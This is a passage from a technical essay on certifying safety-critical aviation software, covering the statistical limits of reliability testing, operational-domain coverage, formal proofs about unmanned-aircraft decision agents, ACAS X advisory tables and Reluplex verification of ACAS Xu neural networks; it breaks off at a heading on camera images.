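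Butler and Finelli, at NASA, used a stricter requirement in their example, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would take 1.1 million years on average to produce its first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They add that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies because these systems are so expensive.

Testing takes less time for systems that seldom have to act. If a program receives one input a month in service and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same requirement takes an expected 16 days. But a digital flight-control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so engineers cannot shorten its testing in this way.

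### Attempts to shorten the test

Developers normally fix each bug they find and keep testing, so failures become rarer. A reliability growth model extrapolates that trend. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after one fix and 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour requirement after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed, and the figures for the other five programs were also in the tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

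*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why removing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini see only one way to regain confidence, which is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure from the fix.

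Another approach borrows from hardware, where engineers install three computers and take a majority vote. Three teams could each write a version of the same program. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, that gives roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. They report an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

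Software versions written by separate teams may tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams never make the same mistake for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Testing can't rule out these joint failures at the level required. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure.

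### What earlier evidence can add

Before testing a program, a manufacturer already knows who wrote it, how they worked and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with the result of a test, and Littlewood and Strigini used it to see how much the prior evidence could help.

They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should believe that

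P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand failure-free hours give an even chance of another thousand. For an even chance of a billion hours, the observer needs to see a billion failure-free hours, which is not much better than the 3 billion of the classical bound. A confident observer needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that prior confidence. In one example, the requirement was an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the test could last only a thousand. The observer essentially had to believe before the test began that the system would meet the requirement.

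Such a belief might come from a development method's track record. If a method has succeeded in all n past projects, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the expected probability of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, this is 0.9. Even this figure holds only if the next project is like the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

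Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in a short review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), and put more weight on the probability that a program is perfect, the first factor in Rushby's inequality. Good development practice aims to avoid and remove faults altogether, so it is better evidence that a program is perfect than that it has any particular failure rate.

Estimating the chance that a program is perfect, instead of its failure rate, helps most with systems that stay in service for a long time. If engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a program is perfect, the chance of any failure is at most 10%, whether the fleet flies 10⁷ hours or 10⁹. With testing alone, they would need 9 × 10⁷ failure-free hours to be 90% sure of no failure in the next 10⁷. But someone has to justify the 90%. According to the track-record formula, eight perfect predecessors would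 be enough, but nobody can know that those programs are perfect, only that they haven't failed yet. Formal proofs might be better evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that it set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible since 1993. In such tests, more of the doubt concerns the simulator and the program that marks each answer right or wrong. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but notes the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way.

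### Whether the tests resemble service

The 3/n bound assumes that engineers draw the tests at random from the conditions the system will meet in service, in the proportions in which those conditions will occur. Littlewood and Strigini state the same assumption for predictions from test data, and add that nobody knows how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

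If the tests leave some conditions out, the most that engineers can say is

failure rate in service ≤ failure rate in conditions like those tested + rate at which other conditions arise.

The second term covers the worst case, in which the program fails whenever it meets something outside the tests. The closed-world assumption sets this term to zero. In the vertical encounter, suppose that every simulated intruder climbs at most 50 feet per step, while real aircraft meet one that climbs 100 feet about once in 10,000 flight-hours. Three billion test hours without a failure bring the first term down to 10⁻⁹, but the second is still 10⁻⁴, and more tests of the same kind can't reduce it. Engineers need separate evidence that the missing conditions are rare enough or that the aircraft can survive them.

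The bound also assumes that the program stays the same. Random choices are consistent with this assumption as long as their probabilities are constant, but learning in service violates it because the failure-free hours then come from earlier versions of the program. So statistical testing, like formal proof, works much better for nondeterminism than for adaptation.

Frozen models avoid the problem only until their next release. If a manufacturer retrains a model every three months and 500 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 375,000 hours on each version before it is replaced. Even with no failures, that supports a failure rate of only about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Experience with earlier versions surely provides some evidence if the changes are small, but a small change in a network's weights can sometimes cause a large change in its behaviour.

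### Structural coverage of a network

Since testing can't run for long enough, certifiers also check whether the tests have at least reached every part of the program. MC/DC is a demanding way to check this for hand-written Level A code, but it is almost trivial to satisfy for a neural network.

If a network is trained to follow the earlier climb rule, A and (B or C), the rule doesn't appear anywhere in the resulting code. The inference code, which turns an input into an output, consists mostly of loops that multiply numbers by stored weights, add them up and apply a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. One input runs every line. Some of the sums will usually be negative and others positive, so the same input probably also takes both branches of the only decision in the loops. A tester can therefore reach full coverage with one or two inputs, whether the network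 has learned the rule, its opposite or nothing.

Testers could measure coverage of the network's units instead of its lines of code. But inputs that switch each unit on and off are fairly easy to find, so covering every unit is a weak test, and there are too many combinations of on and off units to test them all. A network with 300 on/off units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although many can never occur.

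In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) argues that full structural coverage of a neural network is too easy to reach and can't detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or a shortage of training data. Structural coverage exposes unexplained code in conventional programs, but it can't do the same in a network because the same weights produce both intended and unintended behaviour.

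Cofer sorts unintended behaviour by where it occurs:

- Generalisation concerns inputs inside the operating domain that fall between the training examples.
- Stability concerns small disturbances around a training example, which may cause a large change in the output.
- Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the domain.

He gives the example of a collision-avoidance network that Boeing built. A formal analysis showed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction at a dangerously short distance, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Line coverage would be the same for both encounters.

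Cofer is more hopeful about small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Engineers can test some of these at high resolution across the whole domain, or round each input to one of the values in the training data so that no input falls between those values. Camera images have far too many possible values for this. For these small networks, at least, engineers can measure coverage of operating conditions rather than coverage of code.

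### Counting combinations of conditions

A simple way to measure coverage of the ODD is to divide each parameter into bins and count the combinations, or cells, that the tests visit. Ten parameters with ten bins each make 10 billion cells, and a million tests can visit at most 0.01% of them. A simulator that ran a thousand tests per second could visit every cell in about four months, but with twenty such parameters it would need about 3 billion years.

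Engineers can settle for covering every pair of values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 100 combinations of values. A single test covers one combination for every pair, so a few hundred well-chosen tests are enough. These tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low altitude, a strong tailwind and an intruder above.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, try to make full coverage feasible by reducing the number of cells. They merge related parameters where they can, work out how the rest depend on each other, and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless before counting the cells. They tested this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid another. VerticalCAS has only five parameters, so they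 didn't need to merge any.

| Stage | Cells |
|---|---|
| Relative altitude (100 bins), own vertical rate (32), intruder's vertical rate (32), time to closest approach (60), previous advisory (9) | 55,296,000 |
| With one bin each for intruder's vertical rate and previous advisory | 192,000 |
| After removing cells as impossible or harmless | 76,416 |
| Remaining cells that existing simulation data visited | 2,001 |

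They removed a cell if the aircraft, climbing or descending at up to 3,200 feet per minute, could not come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude in the time left. They also removed cells in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2.62% of the remaining cells. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The low figure is less important than the list of uncovered cells, which engineers can turn into new tests.

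Physics accounts for very little of the total reduction. The largest step, a factor of 288, came from collapsing two parameters. Stefani and colleagues justify this by noting that the intruder flew level in all their scenarios and that the previous advisory doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. The final count therefore leaves out climbing intruders, the case for which the proof failed in the earlier example.

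I would also question their claim that removing the diverging encounters discards nothing relevant to safety.

An aircraft that is above the intruder and climbing is safe unless the program wrongly tells it to descend. The paper calls coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, because a cell counts as covered after one visit, whatever the program did there.

Visiting a cell once also leaves open whether the data contain common and rare conditions in sensible proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, address this by choosing a target distribution for each parameter and measuring how far the data depart from it. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

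D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of cases that should fall in bin x and Q(x) is the share that does. D is zero for a perfect match. They propose to call anything below 0.05 excellent and anything from 0.5 upwards a failure, and they stress that these are not regulatory limits.

Time to closest approach scored 0.0002. Relative altitude scored 1.04, a clear failure, even though the data filled 89.65% of its bins. Most of the simulated encounters were within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution extended over 2,800 feet in each direction. The same altitude data counted as "good" under a second measure, Cramér's V, so the result depends partly on the choice of measure. It also depends on the target, which came from expert judgement rather than recorded traffic. A failing score shows that the data differ from what the experts assumed, and either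 could misrepresent real encounters.

This check evaluates each parameter separately. Suppose altitude and time each have ten bins and the data fill both evenly, but every low altitude comes with a short time and every high altitude with a long one. Both parameters get a perfect score, yet the data may cover only 10 of the 100 combinations. The group therefore counts combinations in a separate second step.

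Neither method can reveal a parameter that nobody listed, because the cells are combinations of listed parameters and only listed parameters have target distributions. If ice on the wings halves the climb rate, engineers can visit all 76,416 cells with clean wings and report complete coverage. Repeating tests within a cell might give them a hint. Different results can mean that an unlisted parameter matters, although coarse bins or random choices in the program could also explain them. But the missing parameter can cause different results only if it varies during the tests, and in a simulator it won't vary unless somebody has programmed it to.

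### Domains drawn from data, and unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to record what aircraft actually do and derive the domain from the recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give each recorded state i a bell-shaped score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that state and falls towards zero with distance. They combine the scores into

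α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)),

which is high if x is close to at least one recorded state or moderately close to several. A condition belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. They set the threshold with recordings that they had kept aside, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of ordinary conditions. If they also have examples that lie outside the domain, they narrow the nearby bells until those examples score low.

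They tested this method on 622,110 recorded states from a vertical collision-avoidance system and 385,925 from a horizontal one, whose domains they already knew. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of ordinary conditions, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted belonged to the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points in the vertical system's domain and 46% of those in the horizontal system's, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain.

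A simpler method draws the smallest convex shape around the data, which also encloses any holes in the data. When the researchers deliberately excluded a region of the vertical domain, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% after training on examples from the region.

Building the domain from recorded data can reveal something that experts missed, such as a combination of speed and altitude that never occurs in practice. It could also bring in a parameter they neglected, if the recorder stored it. But a quantity that nobody recorded isn't in x, so two flights that differ only in that quantity look identical. Christensen and colleagues also warn that their domain shows where data are dense, not where flight is safe. It therefore includes unsafe conditions that occur in the recordings and excludes safe ones that don't.

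The same score can serve as an alarm for inputs unlike the training data, because a low α(x) suggests that the system is in conditions far from any its developers recorded. Such an alarm has several limits.

False alarms are the most visible problem. If the threshold excludes 10% of ordinary conditions, a system with ten inputs per second would raise one false alarm per second on average. Developers can lower the threshold, but then the system accepts more unfamiliar inputs. The statistical guarantee covers false alarms but not missed ones, and it holds only if future ordinary inputs resemble the ones kept aside. The method forces a low score at the outside examples that developers supply, but they can't supply examples of events nobody has thought of. Christensen and colleagues have not tested how well the method works when conditions change between development and service.

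An event that developers didn't consider can also produce familiar inputs. If an intruder reports an altitude that is off by 300 feet, the program receives an ordinary number and the alarm doesn't go off. Even when an input is familiar, a network can respond badly, as Boeing's did to the oncoming intruder. Developers could train a second network to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but Christensen and colleagues avoid this because that network would need its own training data, assurance and operating domain.

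### Licensing by demonstrated competence

Aviation authorities face a similar problem with human pilots, whom they license after far fewer than 3 billion hours of flight. In the United States, a person can qualify as a private pilot with 40 hours of flight time. Forty hours without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 13 hours. Authorities still let new pilots fly, but they restrict what those pilots may do and lift restrictions as they pass further tests.

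*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Air Force's research laboratory, proposes licensing autonomous systems on the model of a driver's licence. A licence would permit a system to carry out specified missions in specified environments. To obtain one, developers would state each claim about the system's behaviour, collect evidence from proofs, tests and operating history, and give an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

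The permission could expand in stages. A reconnaissance drone that struggles in wind might first be licensed for light winds over flat terrain, then for either stronger winds or terrain with obstacles, but not both together, and finally for general use. A system that learns would need periodic recertification, and Tate and colleagues argue that its testing may never end.

Testing may also avoid the difficulty of specifying good behaviour in advance, because an examiner, human or automatic, can score what the system did without knowing the best action beforehand. For example, an examiner can easily see that a vehicle has got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a good path over it is hard. This suits requirements that people find easier to recognise than to write down, although the examiner still needs a standard for the outcome.

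Staged licensing has an advantage over coverage in a simulator because real flights expose the system to parameters that nobody listed. By the 3/n calculation, a condition that arises once in 1,000 flight-hours has about a 95% chance of turning up within 3,000 hours. One that arises once in a million hours probably won't turn up in that time, but that rate could still be a thousand times too high for a condition that causes a catastrophic failure. Early restrictions limit the harm from whatever does turn up, as long as they keep the aircraft away from people.

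The comparison with pilots is weak. A pilot's flight test can be short because the examiner already assumes a lot about people. Someone who lands well on one runway will recognise the next one even if the paint has faded. Pilots also generally know when they are confused, can ask for help, and don't want to crash. A program may pass the same test without any of these traits. Its success on one runway may depend on an image detail that no person would notice, which is the kind of instability Cofer describes.

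This objection also has a statistical basis. Authorities have long experience of people who passed similar tests, and a new applicant is another member of that population. Littlewood and Strigini warn that inferring a new product's behavior from past products fails if the new one doesn't belong to the population that supplied the evidence. A new kind of autonomous system may have no such population, so its examiners can infer much less from the same test performance.

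Tate and colleagues partly avoid the objection, because their licence requires proofs, a record of how developers built the system, and monitoring in operation, in addition to a driving test. But the more the licence relies on these additions, the less the proposal resembles licensing a person, and each addition depends on its own assumptions.

Software has some advantages over pilots in testing. An examiner can test a program for thousands of hours without tiring it and can repeat a difficult encounter exactly. If the software is frozen, every copy is the same, so evidence from one aircraft applies to the whole fleet in a way that one pilot's record doesn't apply to other pilots. But if one copy has a dangerous flaw, so do all the others, and they may all meet the condition that triggers it on the same day.

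## Formal proofs about autonomous flight software

Several research groups have carried out exhaustive proofs on systems much closer to real flight software than the 7,749-state encounter. These systems range from a program that determines when an unmanned aircraft may taxi to neural networks that select which way it should turn.

### Decision agents and the Rules of the Air

The manufacturer of an ordinary aircraft doesn't have to certify the pilot, but an unmanned aircraft's software takes over some of the pilot's decisions. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, argues that because pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, a proof that the software follows them too would be useful evidence. The paper does not claim that such a proof would be enough for approval.

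The group checked three rules from the UK version, which is about 15,000 words long. Under these rules, an aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision, must make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission. The group left out rules that mention particular heights and distances, and rules that depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention.

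The program being checked, called the Executive, makes the high-level decisions. In the environment model, a sensor unit could report an approaching aircraft at any time, a navigation unit could ask for a new heading at any time, and air traffic control could grant or refuse clearance to taxi. The model deliberately omitted positions, speeds and weather, because the Executive receives information only through these messages, and letting them arrive arbitrarily covers every situation they can describe. All three rules held. A simple version of the program took milliseconds to check, and a version built from explicit beliefs, goals and plans took minutes to hours.

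Next, the group made the Executive more like a human pilot. If the oncoming aircraft dropped its left wing, suggesting a left turn, the Executive would turn left too. Turning left breaks the written rule, so they rewrote the property to require a right turn only when the other aircraft intends to turn right or its intention is unknown. A good pilot would probably do the same. But the proof now shows that the program follows the researchers' interpretation of the rule, and a regulator would have to accept that interpretation before relying on the proof.

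In a later paper, Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the work to 23 properties. Seven came from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others came from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. Three of the seven rules, all about avoiding other aircraft, became the same formula:

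□(B(intruder) ⇒ ◇B(emergency avoidance))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "now or at some later time", and B marks a belief the program has stored. Whenever the Executive has a stored belief that there is an intruder, it must, then or later, have a stored belief that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase.

The formula specifies neither a right turn nor a deadline, so a program that entered the phase an hour later would satisfy it. A separate planner chooses the turn, and the researchers assume that it chooses correctly, that the flight controls carry out the plan and that the sensors are accurate. Their proof therefore covers one component's decisions, but avoiding a collision also depends on the other components.

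One rule requires a separation of at least 500 feet, so checking it required a model that included distances. The model had a single intruder that flew head-on at the same constant altitude as the aircraft and never changed course. The model checker varied the range of the aircraft's sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps and found no separation below 500 feet in any of the 1,001 versions of this one encounter.

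They also compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The results differed partly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly. A realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than the simulator's. Overestimating separation is unsafe, but at this sensor range the 500-foot rule held in the simulator too.

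A more detailed environment model can also lead the checker to cover less of the program. If the model allows the sensor message to be "intruder" or "no intruder" at any moment, the checker explores the Executive's response to both. If the model instead simulates traffic, and no simulated aircraft approaches head-on, the checker never reaches the code that handles a head-on approach. Webster and his co-authors recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

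The most useful result may be the discovery of a bug. The Executive received the aircraft's fuel level at three points in a mission but deleted the old value at only two, so it could end up holding two fuel levels and approve a route the aircraft couldn't complete. Simulated flights had missed the bug because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. The model checker found it in under six minutes. After the repair, checking the property again took almost two hours.

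### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The FAA developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS X advises the pilot to change or maintain vertical speed, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

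ACAS X's designers did not write rules for when to climb. They described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends on the current state, the chosen action and chance. They gave a near collision a large negative score and an advisory a small one, since pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them too often. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter to score every action a in every state s:

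Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate score, P is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′, and the last term is the score of the best action a′ available in that state.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 10 (both numbers are fictional). If issuing no advisory leaves a 1 in 500 chance of a near collision, the average penalty is 20 points, so an advisory that removes the risk is better. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the average penalty is only 5 points, and the system issues no advisory. The table therefore allows some risk by design, and how much depends on the scores and on the probabilities in the encounter model.

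ACAS X uses a table with scores for about 648 billion states. Each state combines seven quantities: relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, horizontal distance, relative horizontal speed, and the angle between the aircraft's relative motion and the line joining them. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest entries and, with some additional rules, picks the action with the highest score.

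### A proof to compare with the table

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked the table against an independent model, because analysing the model that produced the table would carry over many of its assumptions. Their model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions, such as issuing an advisory, with continuous motion. They considered a direct proof about the table intractable, since it defines more than 29 million interpolation regions. Instead, they proved which starting positions and speeds are safe for each kind of advisory, and then compared these safe regions with the table.

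Their model assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot obeys each advisory within a fixed delay and accelerates vertically at a stated minimum rate, usually a quarter of gravity. If an aircraft climbing at v must reach a climb rate of u, and accelerates at that minimum rate a, its height gain after t seconds is

ut − (u − v)²/(2a)

once it has reached u. A pilot who accelerates harder or climbs faster ends up higher, so this is the lowest path that the advisory allows. Any intruder that stays safely below the lowest path, or to the side of it, is safe from all the others too. The proof can therefore cover infinitely many pilot responses by examining one.

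For example, two aircraft at the same altitude fly level towards each other at a combined 800 feet per second. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and responds at once. By the formula, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The intruder must still be 500 feet away at that point, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start at least about 4,950 feet apart. The theorem gives this condition for any speeds, delays and accelerations, and KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about hybrid systems, checked the proof.

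The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which offers a method that derives a formula for the safe region automatically. Most of the effort went into simplifying the arithmetic, because the automatic procedure for deciding whether such formulas are true is very slow when they contain many variables. Writing the safe region in two forms made the work easier. One form refers to every future moment, which suits a proof, but *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes it as too inefficient to check aboard a real aircraft. The other is a set of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. Jeannin's group proved the two forms equivalent and used the inequalities to check the table, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

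A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory did not satisfy the proved condition but another available advisory did. The ranges below cover different assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration.

| Condition | States checked | Counterexamples | States where no advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advisory is safe if the pilot follows it forever | about 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
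| The advisory is safe if a later one can correct it | 648 billion | 32 million to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

Most of the disagreements under the first condition seem harmless. ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if needed, so its first advisory doesn't have to be safe forever. The second condition allows for this, and far fewer counterexamples remain. Even these aren't all dangerous, because the researchers proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but not necessary. The counts also don't measure risk in flight, since a state that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one.

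In one counterexample, an advisory creates a danger. The aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is 600 feet above it, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. If both hold their vertical speeds, the aircraft climbs through the intruder's altitude early and passes about 560 feet above it. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at the minimum rate, the aircraft gains only about 68 more feet while the intruder descends 500, so they pass about 32 feet apart vertically.

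That near collision happens only if no later advisory corrects the first. ACAS X's developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and were already changing it. In another counterexample, a descending aircraft receives an advisory from the table to keep descending while a faster-descending intruder catches up from above. By the time a second advisory takes effect, neither the strongest descent nor the strongest climb can prevent a near collision, though climbing from the start would have prevented it.

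Jeannin and his co-authors call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They checked an early version only at its stored states, not at the interpolated values between them, and assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Their theorem applies to all the continuous motion in the model, but they haven't proved that ACAS X always meets the theorem's conditions.

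### Letting the intruder manoeuvre

The most restrictive assumption in that proof is that the intruder flies straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) replaced this assumption by treating the encounter as a game. The system issues an advisory, the pilot chooses a vertical acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do, and the intruder then chooses its own acceleration within a limit. They proved that from the safe region the pilot always has a choice that prevents a near collision.

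This theorem covers many more intruders, but its guarantee about the pilot's response is weaker. In the 2016 proof, every response that obeys the advisory is safe. In the game, the guarantee is only that at least one response is safe, so a pilot who does the minimum the advisory requires may not be safe.

The proofs also need a limit on the intruder, because no strategy works against an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre one's own, as in the vertical encounter, where an intruder could copy every move. Cleaveland's group therefore require the intruder to be less manoeuvrable. Of their seven models, three keep it flying straight, three let it manoeuvre vertically, and one lets it manoeuvre horizontally, but none lets it do both. KeYmaera X took between 18 seconds and half an hour to recheck the finished proofs, so the main effort is the human work of finding them.

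The theorem covers an identical aircraft with its own copy of ACAS X only if something keeps that aircraft well within its physical limits, because it is otherwise just as manoeuvrable as the first. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, an earlier proof about TCAS assumed that two equipped aircraft would end up with opposite advisories. That assumption excludes the case in which two aircraft running copies of the same program both climb.

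### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal advice. Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which worried developers because certified aircraft computers have little to spare. Researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table. The prototype used 45 networks, which took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and a rounded value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

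Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft, and the speeds of both. The network scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, x). It is either on, and passes x along, or off, and outputs zero. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to a linear formula, and standard methods can then quickly determine whether any input in a region violates a given linear property. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, or combinations of on and off units, which is too many to check one by one.

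*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of the case splits that ReLUs can require. To prove a property, it searches for an input that violates it. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, using an extension of the simplex method for linear problems. If it can correct them all, it has found a counterexample.

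Reluplex also tracks the range of each value. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x − 1). If the property concerns only inputs from 2 to 3, the unit is always on, so Reluplex can ignore the case where it is off. If x can be anything from 0 to 3, the unit may be on or off, but Reluplex splits the problem into two cases only after it has had to repair the same unit five times. Each split narrows the ranges further, and the researchers often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

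They tested ten properties. The table gives seven of them, in plain words.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
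| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

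Each of the other three properties concerned one network. Reluplex proved them all, in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

The 35 networks that broke the second property turned out to be acceptable. They tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The proof attempt revealed that the requirement was wrong, or at least too strict. The proofs could also be wrong, because Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed. The researchers monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee correct results.

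These run times are now dated, and speed does not change what a property covers. In 2017, on eight simple questions with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. By 2023, Cofer could list several newer network verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet, and a competition that compared such tools. Brat, in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, describes a NASA tool, SafeDNN, that works backwards from a desired output to a set of safe inputs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) offers a framework for convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and still cites the ACAS Xu proofs as a sign that Reluplex could work on real-world networks.

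### One output or a whole encounter

The ACAS Xu properties concern a network's answer at a single moment. If N(s) is the advisory in state s, D is a set of states and G is the set of acceptable advisories, a proof of this kind shows that

N(s) is in G for every s in D.

The third property in the table doesn't guarantee that the aircraft avoids a collision. Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and the system advises a weak left turn in one second and a weak right turn in the next. Neither advisory is "clear of conflict", so the property holds, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft continues towards the intruder. The results don't suggest that the networks behave like this.

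A proof about the whole encounter must include the aircraft's motion. The next state depends on the current state, the advisory and the intruder's move w:

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, N(sₖ), wₖ).

A closed-loop proof must show that no sequence of permitted moves leads to a near collision, given that each advisory changes the inputs to the next one. One way to attempt this is reachability analysis. Researchers start with a set of states, find every advisory the networks could give there, calculate where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeat. They usually have to enlarge the set slightly at each step to keep the calculation manageable. If the enlarged set never includes a near collision, the system is safe in the model. If it does, the cause may be a real danger or just the enlargement.

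Safe regions could provide a shortcut. If researchers proved that a network always chooses an advisory that is safe in the current state, a theorem like Jeannin's would establish safety for the rest of the encounter. But the boundaries of these regions are curved, because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola. Cleaveland's group point out that the solvers used for networks don't support continuous motion and can handle only regions with straight boundaries, which the group consider a severe limit. Researchers can approximate a curve with many short straight pieces, but each piece adds to the work.

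Engineers can still find serious faults by proving properties of single outputs. In 2023, Cong Liu, Darren Cofer and Denis Osipychev used Marabou to analyse the Boeing collision-avoidance network mentioned earlier. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer classes this as unintended behaviour. Whether it would lead to a collision depends on what the network does just before and after, which a proof about one output does not cover. But engineers can see that the network should not continue straight ahead there without a proof about the whole encounter.

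### Why camera images are harder

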